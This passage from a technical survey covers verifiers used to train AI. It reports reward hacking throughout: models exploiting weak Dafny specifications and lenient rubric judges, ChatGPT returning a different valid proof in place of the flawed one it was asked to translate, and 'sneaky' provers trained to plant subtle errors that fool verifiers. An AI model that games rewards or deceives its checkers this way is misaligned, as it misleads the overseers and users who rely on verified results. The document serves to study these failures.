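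Freezing a specification does not help if it is already weak. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit flaws in the tasks. Some postconditions were too weak, some task files contained helper functions that gave away the answer, and programs earned partial credit just for compiling. Tan calls this specification hacking. An audit for changes to the specifications would have found nothing, because the model could exploit a weak specification without changing it.

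Tan then filtered out the weak, leaky and trivial tasks, leaving 1,149. Training on these started at 0.3%, peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The gap between 58.1% and 24.7% shows how much a reward can depend on which specifications are in the training set. It does not measure hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks that the model could have solved honestly.

A larger model that got up to four tries per task, and saw the verifier's errors after each failure, reached 31.1% on the filtered tasks. Tan warns against crediting the gain to the extra tries, since the model, the reward and the training software also changed.

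Specifications written by models carry the same risk. Ma and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Zeng and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, which found that models wrote some weakened specifications. In mathematics, AlphaProof's translator mistranslated two in five test problems, so users would have to read its translations before relying on a proof.

Tan distinguishes the given specification from the intended one, and the verifier checks proofs only against the given one. Rewarding verified proofs can therefore push a model toward proving the statement it receives, but it doesn't show whether that statement was the intended one.

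Ma and colleagues measured something close to this gap on SWE-Proof. They asked the model for a repair to a real Python project, along with a separate Nagini program that captures the required behaviour and a proof of that program. They graded the repair with the project's own tests, which the model never saw. The proof is about the Nagini program, so an accepted proof doesn't guarantee that the repair works. With a proof specialist's help, the share of held-out problems with an accepted proof rose during training from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the share with a working repair rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without the specialist, accepted proofs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but working repairs showed no clear upward trend.

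### The Riemann hypothesis: a short statement with a very long proof

Alpöge's 17-million-line proof is far too long for people to read, but the people who checked it could address each of these gaps without reading it. They used several checkers in case one was faulty. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that these included Lean's official kernel and two others, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

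The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked for hidden assumptions and confirmed that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), an independent kernel written in Rust also accepted the whole proof. The checkers used two independent comparison tools to make sure that an easier statement had not been substituted, and confirmed that the theorem is identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities then certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

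People still have to read the definition, which is only a few lines long. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The condition is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Mathlib has to assign one anyway.

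The definition also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a reader has to trust or check that as well. Loeffler and Stoll give some reason to trust it, because in the same project they used the same theory of zeta and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof impossible. The formal statement also predates the proof, so nobody could have written it to fit the proof.

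The check establishes that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. Alpöge said he had released the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft explanation to help others follow the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers an award.

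### Navier-Stokes: a checked theorem and an unchecked paper

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow breaks down after a finite time. The release included a paper in ordinary mathematical language and Lean code that OpenAI described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't contain the same argument.

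One difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in a lemma that bounds the size of one function in terms of another. To control the first m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The two proofs also sum different infinite series, one with terms that shrink like an inverse cube and the other like an inverse fourth power.

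The paper and the Lean code also differ in how they bound a term involving the fluid's pressure. The paper states its bound using one measure of the flow, while the Lean code uses two and reaches its bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

They also reproduced the problem on a small scale. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked it to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the one ChatGPT was asked to translate was wrong.

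This happens because the usual procedure has the model revise its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, without comparing the code with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, since someone then has to check the translation too.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. But the result is about resolving ambiguities in all possible texts, and people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

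The mismatch does not cast doubt on the main theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check gives no assurance that the paper's argument is right, so the paper needs the same review as any other. They do not claim that the argument is wrong.

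Errors in written arguments matter because other mathematicians build on those arguments. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI and withdrew three of them the next day. The Indian Express reported that a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two used. OpenAI has formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 in Lean. A reader who wants only the main result of one of those 300 can read its formal statement and rely on the check. To use a lemma from the paper, the reader has to find a matching Lean theorem or check the written proof. For the Navier-Stokes lemma, Lean supports the version with m + 5 derivatives, but the stronger claim with m + 4 rests on the paper's written argument.

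## Can a second model do the checking when there is no formal checker?

A second model can do much of the checking. Models trained against learned verifiers have written proofs in ordinary language that earned gold-medal scores at the IMO. But a learned verifier makes mistakes, and the model it scores gains reward by exploiting them. No fixed program can check an argument in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper, so researchers have tried to train verifiers that are hard to fool.

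### The first prover-verifier games

A verifier that sees only honest arguments may learn to accept any argument. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a small verifier to answer yes-or-no questions alongside a stronger prover that always argues for yes, even when the correct answer is no. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, so their incentives conflict only when the correct answer is no.

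In one of their tasks, a 10 × 10 image of red and blue squares contains one 3 × 3 plus, and the verifier must decide whether the plus has a certain colour. The verifier can process only part of the image, but the prover can suggest where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if it had the right colour. Otherwise, it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered no. The models learned this arrangement without being programmed to use it. The position serves as a certificate, much as 4 and −5 did for the divisor.

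The verifier could have been accurate during training without checking anything, by picking up on a "tell", some habit in the prover's messages that goes with wrong answers. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by directly adjusting the messages to make the verifier as convinced as possible. The verifier still rejected all the false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those with adjusted messages. Under the same attacks, a verifier whose prover had always argued for the truth rejected none of the false claims.

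The game works only if the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover does. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any difference between the prover's messages in true and false cases, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, the prover adapts to it, and the verifier does best with a rule that no prover can exploit. Anil and colleagues proved that the stable outcomes of this version are exactly the sound and complete ones. The verifier must also commit before it sees the question, or it could simply adopt the rule "always answer yes" for a question whose answer is yes.

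The proof assumes that a sound and complete verifier exists among those that training could produce, and that training reaches a stable outcome. In the experiments, Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, but this procedure can also settle into a state where the verifier ignores the prover, so the attacks on the frozen verifier matter more than the theorem.

### Solutions that people can check in 45 seconds

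Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this game with models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible while still ending in the right answer.

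OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a test of legibility in which 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They made about 16,000 judgments. The contractors could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions by the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. On solutions by the model trained for correct answers, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors.

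Kirchner and colleagues then added a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went in rounds:

1. Train a fresh verifier to tell solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones. The examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Prompt the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
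3. Reward the helpful prover for convincing solutions with right answers, and the sneaky prover for convincing solutions with wrong answers. A solution is convincing if the verifier scores it highly.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's examples, return both models to their starting points, and begin the next round.

A program compared each final answer with a stored one, so the method works only on problems with known answers. It doesn't label individual steps, so a solution that reaches the right answer by a faulty argument counts as correct.

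The sneaky prover needed more training each round to fool the verifier, and the flaws in its solutions became smaller. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that figure, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

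The helpful prover improved in both respects. By the end, the contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and it solved far more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model carried over to people. The experiment used one fairly easy dataset with standardized solutions, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with research mathematics or long programs.

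They also report that contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the trend.

### Why the reward formula mattered

Kirchner and colleagues tried three reward formulas. The table applies them to four solutions by the helpful prover. The verifier's scores are hypothetical and average zero.

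| Final answer | Verifier's score | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated convincingness | Convincingness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The correctness-gated formula gives every wrong answer −2 and every right answer the verifier's score. It fits the theory, which requires every right answer from the helpful prover to earn more than every wrong one. The signed formula gives −1 to any answer with a below-average score, right or wrong. For above-average scores, it uses the score itself if the answer is right and the negative of the score if the answer is wrong. This breaks the theory's requirement because a right answer with a poor explanation earns −1, while a mildly convincing wrong one earns −0.5.

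The signed formula nevertheless worked better. With the gated formula, the two roles soon developed distinct styles, and a very small classifier could tell which role had written a solution. The verifier could then do well by recognizing the sneaky style, without learning much about errors. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, and the number began to rise only from round 5. With the signed formula, the classifier could also tell the roles apart early on, but by the last round it did little better than chance. Kirchner and colleagues tuned one training setting for the signed formula and reused it for the gated one, so the comparison may be unfair to the gated formula.

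The last formula does not include correctness or roles, so it rewards the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round, the prover's accuracy eventually collapsed, and Kirchner and colleagues stopped once it fell below 20%. Training on the resulting mistakes made the verifier somewhat harder to fool. The pilot study found no significant gain for human judges.

### Verifiers that were too small or too large

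The results were similar for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and the final prover had low accuracy and poor legibility. One of its solutions to a question about a father's age opens with repeated promises to define useful concepts and later adds up sums of money. A verifier that can't follow a solution can't reward clarity, so the prover learns to write whatever text raises the score.

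A verifier as large as the prover also failed, but in a different way. The prover became accurate but stayed hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A capable verifier may also not need clear writing, because it can follow a tangled solution that a person could not follow in 45 seconds. They could not rule out that both verifier sizes would work with better settings.

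This limits how far the method can be extended. People don't match either extreme, and the gap between prover and verifier that works best for school problems may not be best for harder ones.

### The legibility tax and the translator

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, training with the prover-verifier game produced about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

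The tax may arise because the model works out the answer and explains it in the same text, and writing a tidy explanation may not be the best way to find the answer. Kim and Lee therefore train a solver for correct answers alone and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution in a checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. The players in the game are the verifier, a faithful translator, and a sneaky translator that has access to the right answer and argues for a different one.

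The solver and the translators each had seven billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 held-out school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the method's advantage, because the prover in Kim and Lee's version of that game lost more than half its accuracy, while OpenAI's lost about a quarter. Kim and Lee suggest that their prover lost accuracy because it had no room to reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator can use the solver's working.

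Kim and Lee ran no test with human judges, so nobody knows whether the translations are easier for people to check. One of their samples gives reason for doubt. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator writes down 42, computes 3 × 42 = 126, and gives the answer 168 without adding the two numbers. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. The translation from before training was wordier but included the addition.

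A faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes, and the solver is wrong on 43% of the problems. The method protects the user from these wrong answers only if the verifier rejects them. Kim and Lee report accuracy and faithfulness but no rejection rate.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over several rounds, sometimes of two provers that can't talk to each other. Complexity theory suggests that this could let the verifier check harder problems. One message is enough for problems whose solutions are quick to check. Shamir's theorem shows that many rounds are enough for any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Two separated provers extend this to even more problems, because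 the verifier can check their answers against each other.

A small experiment shows why it helps to let the verifier question the prover. The task is to decide whether two networks of about ten points have the same structure. The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover finds it, the networks probably have the same structure. Only the version with one prover and several rounds learned the task well. The versions with two provers did not improve, perhaps because they were harder to learn.

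The larger experiment was closer to practical use. GPT-4o acted as prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini acted as verifier, judging whether a Python program met a description in ordinary English. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. A verifier that questioned one or two provers over several rounds was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone. As a rough measure of worst-case behaviour, Hammond and Adam-Day also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, and found the fewest when the verifier questioned two provers.

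Part of the advantage may come from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone had come to reject too much. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses in training with the true labels, its average accuracy rose sharply, while that of the question-and-answer versions changed little. The same change improved the worst-case results of every version, and two provers debating each other did particularly well.

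### Grading steps, then whole proofs

Another line of research trains verifiers on human judgments. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewards for individual steps with rewards for final answers on school word problems. The two produced similar numbers of right answers, but rewarding steps left fewer errors in the reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on human labels for the steps of many solutions to harder problems. A learned verifier that scores steps is called a process reward model. Kim and Yun also score individual tactics, but with Lean instead of a learned verifier.

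Labelling steps takes a lot of expert time, and Kirchner and colleagues cite this as a reason to rely on final answers alone. But a proof has no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often declared faulty proofs correct. They therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs and used its grades to train a model that writes proofs.

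Mathematicians graded an initial set of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound logic but small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the problems it finds, and gives a grade. Its basic reward is

1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

This reward has a loophole. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because of a false lemma. A verifier that misses this flaw, invents a different error and also gives 0 earns the full reward. A proof writer that relied on this criticism would try to fix a part of the proof that was already correct.

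Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's criticisms. Mathematicians scored a sample of the verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned from those scores to judge whether the problems in a report exist and justify its grade. Training multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented error can reduce the reward to zero. The meta-verifier's average score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because that score was also part of the reward, the increase shows that the verifier learned to satisfy the meta-verifier, but it is weaker evidence that the criticisms became more accurate.

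### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

The proof writer also grades its own work. It writes a proof and then a critique of that proof, and its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's grade) + 0.24 × (1 − |own grade − verifier's grade|) × (quality of the critique)

The meta-verifier scores the critique's quality. The table assumes full marks for quality.

| Verifier's grade | Own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
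| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gains 0.24 in reward by reporting that its proof failed, and much more by repairing the proof before it finishes. But the incentive to be honest depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the model gets 1.00 for agreeing and 0.76 for reporting that the proof is worthless.

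As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof several times and the meta-verifier check the problems it reported. A proof got a low grade if enough confirmed reports supported that grade, and a perfect grade of 1 if no attempt found a confirmed problem. They discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely, and in spot checks its grades agreed well with the experts'. But if every attempt misses the same error, the faulty proof enters the training data with a perfect grade, and the verifier learns to keep missing that error.

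For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs, examines each one 64 times, and rewrites the best using the criticisms. It stops when a proof passes all 64 examinations or after 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Because mathematicians graded the final proofs, these scores are good evidence that training with the verifier improved the model's actual mathematical ability.

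### Successors in 2026

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used nearly the same reward at Nvidia to train a version of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but dropped the part for self-criticism. Their system combined this model with two others and used no formal prover. Official graders at the 2026 IMO gave it 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

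The system's own verifiers estimated a total of about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of models that played no part in the search. On the two remaining problems, both sets of models gave credit that the official graders withheld, which accounts for the entire excess over the official score. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot.

Repeated grading can't remove such a blind spot. Suppose that each check of a faulty proof has an independent 5% chance of finding the error. All 64 checks then miss it with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%. But if the verifier can't recognize that kind of error, all 64 will miss it. The contest showed that agreement from a second set of models doesn't rule out a blind spot either. By comparison, Moalla and colleagues' system proved all six problems in Lean, which would have rejected a proof with a gap.

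Much smaller models can also be trained with learned verifiers. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. It first imitated 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then learned with GRPO from the grades of a 20-billion-parameter model. Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, this grader had a marking scheme for each problem, written by Gemini 3 Pro, so the method is a form of rubric reward. Each scheme was out of 7 points, gave partial credit for intermediate results, and listed claims that earn nothing.

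The trained model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems, and 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score, when it could revise its work over up to two million tokens. With 16 attempts per problem, only 2% to 3% of the problems had no successful attempt, partly because Qu and colleagues had removed the problems that the starting model never solved. The 20-billion-parameter grader did nearly as well as a version six times its size, but Qwen3 models about as large as the smaller grader couldn't apply the marking schemes reliably.

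### Rejecting typical errors and rejecting every wrong proof

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of examples needed to learn a trustworthy verifier depends heavily on what "trustworthy" means. In the paper's simplest setting, the learner sees step-by-step solutions drawn from a fixed source, each labelled as correct or with its first faulty step. The learner has a family H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

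A candidate that errs on at least a share ε of solutions agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over the whole family gives the chance that any bad candidate survives. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million candidates, a permitted error rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,700 examples. A thousand times as many candidates would require only about 700 more examples.

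The guarantee covers only solutions from the same source. Balcan and colleagues point out that it fails once a model responds to the verifier's feedback. If the verifier objects to step 5 and the model changes that step, the revised solution no longer comes from that source. Repeated attempts also let wrong solutions through, even if the model isn't trying to fool the verifier. If each wrong solution independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is about 63%. Reinforcement learning involves many thousands of attempts and reinforces the ones that pass.

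Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal. On most problems, the verifier must reject every wrong solution, including those unlike anything in its training data. If each problem has only a few accepted solutions and the learner sees them all, it needs no more training problems than it did for the weaker goal. It treats any step that departs from the accepted solutions as an error. As a result, the verifier also rejects valid solutions that aren't on the list, which would make it impractical for mathematics in ordinary language, where the same argument can be worded in many ways.

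Learning a verifier is harder in the realistic case, where a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees one of them at random. Balcan and colleagues give a method that accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier still consistent with the examples accepts it. Since the perfect verifier is always among those candidates, the method never accepts a wrong solution. But the number of examples now grows with the size of the family, not with its logarithm. For a million candidates, their bound for accepting 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems is about 690 million examples. They also construct families for which any method needs at least a quarter as many examples as there are candidates to do well.

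Some families of verifiers avoid this problem. Suppose there are 20 possible kinds of step, and each candidate verifier permits a different selection of them. That makes about a million candidates, but the learner only has to permit the kinds of step it has seen in correct solutions, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of kinds. This is close to a formal system, in which a proof is valid if each step follows a rule from a fixed list. Reasoning in ordinary language has no such list. All these results also assume that the family includes a perfect verifier, and nobody can confirm that this is true of the verifiers a neural network can learn.

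### How training wears down a learned verifier

Unlike the fixed checker of a Self-Proving model, a learned verifier has no proof of soundness. Researchers can only measure how often it accepts a sample of wrong answers. Training a model further against the verifier can also raise the acceptance rate while correctness falls, as in the experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

Attacking the verifier gives a better measurement. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against each frozen verifier and counted the training steps until one succeeded. After the first round of the game, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Against verifiers a thousandth of its size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. The step counts measure only how well a verifier withstood provers from one model family trained with particular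 rewards. A stronger prover or longer attack could still succeed, and Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test against every sneaky prover.

OpenAI and DeepSeek both retrained the verifier on its past mistakes. This fixes the weaknesses that somebody has found, but it needs an outside source of truth, such as stored answers or expert graders. OpenAI always had stored answers to train its verifier on. DeepSeek's verifier eventually learned from labels produced by other models, so only the experts' spot checks could have revealed an error that all the models shared.

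The games also produce a model that is good at deceiving. A sneaky prover is useful for testing verifiers, but the contractors' falling accuracy in OpenAI's pilot is weak evidence that what fools a small model may also fool people. *Neural Interactive Proofs* warns that training strong models to be persuasive could lead to manipulation of humans. A fixed checker doesn't require training a deceptive prover, because a proof of the checker's soundness already covers deceptive provers.

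## What reward takes the place of proof in open-ended tasks?

Researchers usually replace proof with a rubric reward, in which a judge model scores the answer against weighted criteria. This lets them train models on tasks where answers can't be proved correct, such as giving medical advice or answering research questions. But the model being trained can raise its score without improving its answers by exploiting the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric.

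### From criteria to a score

Suppose a pregnant woman asks why her haemoglobin has dropped. The rubric below adapts criteria from medical rubrics quoted in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), and its weights are illustrative. A short answer explains the cause, names two symptoms of anaemia and suggests seeing a doctor. A long answer names ten symptoms but wrongly claims that the drop always harms the baby.

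| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that blood plasma increases more than red cells, which dilutes the blood | +5 | yes | yes |
| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | +3 | no | yes |
| Advises seeing a healthcare provider | +2 | yes | yes |
| Contains a medically incorrect statement | −4 | no | yes |

The judge reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns yes or no for each criterion. A program then computes the reward:

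reward = (positive weights met + negative weights avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

The short answer gets (5 + 2 + 4) / 14, or 0.79, and the long one gets (5 + 3 + 2) / 14, or 0.71. If the judge overlooks the false claim, the long answer gets 1 and training favours it.

HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses a slightly different formula. It subtracts the negative points from the positive points earned and divides by the total positive points available, which gives 0.7 and 0.6 here. For any one question, both formulas only shift and rescale the same point total, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either.

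Another option is to reward only perfect answers. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The model's score on their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. Partial credit worked much better than pass-or-fail when models wrote verified Dafny programs, but the AdvancedIF benchmark counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward matched the test. The fractional reward still did better in one of the benchmark's three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%).

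### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's improvement was real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not count toward the reward.

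Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then computed

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects the 3-point one, the rate is 30%.

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
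|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The training reward kept rising under the weak judge while the panel's score levelled off, but the two scores stayed close under the strong judge, and the exploitation rate did not trend upward. For policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak medical judge rose about as much as it had for smaller ones, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

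The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field. The panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong judge both scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting passes and spotting fails. The weak judge scored about 75. So when the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel is not clearly right, and some of the 15–28% may be the panel's own mistakes.

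HealthBench provides a separate check, using different questions, rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy scored 21.4% before training. With the weak judge, it reached 29.3% at step 200 but fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6%. Each setting had only one training run, so we don't know how much these scores would vary between runs.

### How judges give false credit

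Mahmoud and colleagues used models to describe 53,447 false credits and classify them into three types. The examples here apply these types to the haemoglobin question.

- **Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The rubric asks for three symptoms, and the judge accepts two.
- **Unstated content treated as stated (34.6%).** The answer says only that thinner blood is normal in pregnancy, and the judge infers the explanation about plasma and red cells.
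- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer discusses blood volume in general, and the judge accepts this as the specific claim.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the types of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training.

Real judges have many flaws at once, which makes it hard to see how a policy learns to exploit any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead planted known flaws by adding a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

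The policy exploited a flaw sooner if good answers already tended to have the feature it rewarded. In the instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116, compared with step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in successful answers. A model trained on medical questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 47.4% when trained without a planted flaw and 42.8% before training.

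Catching this during training takes a lot of compute if three frontier models have to mark every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less compute and needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and then compute how probable the same policy finds those answers without the rubric. The difference in average log-probability per token measures how far the policy is from answering as if it had seen the rubric. This gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward never indicated that training should stop. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that an auditing agent with no access to the judge also flagged all six exploited runs with planted flaws.

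### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A more accurate judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the version before this training. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when judging without it.

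| Quality, from 1 to 7, judged without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

They suggest the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer can go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it.

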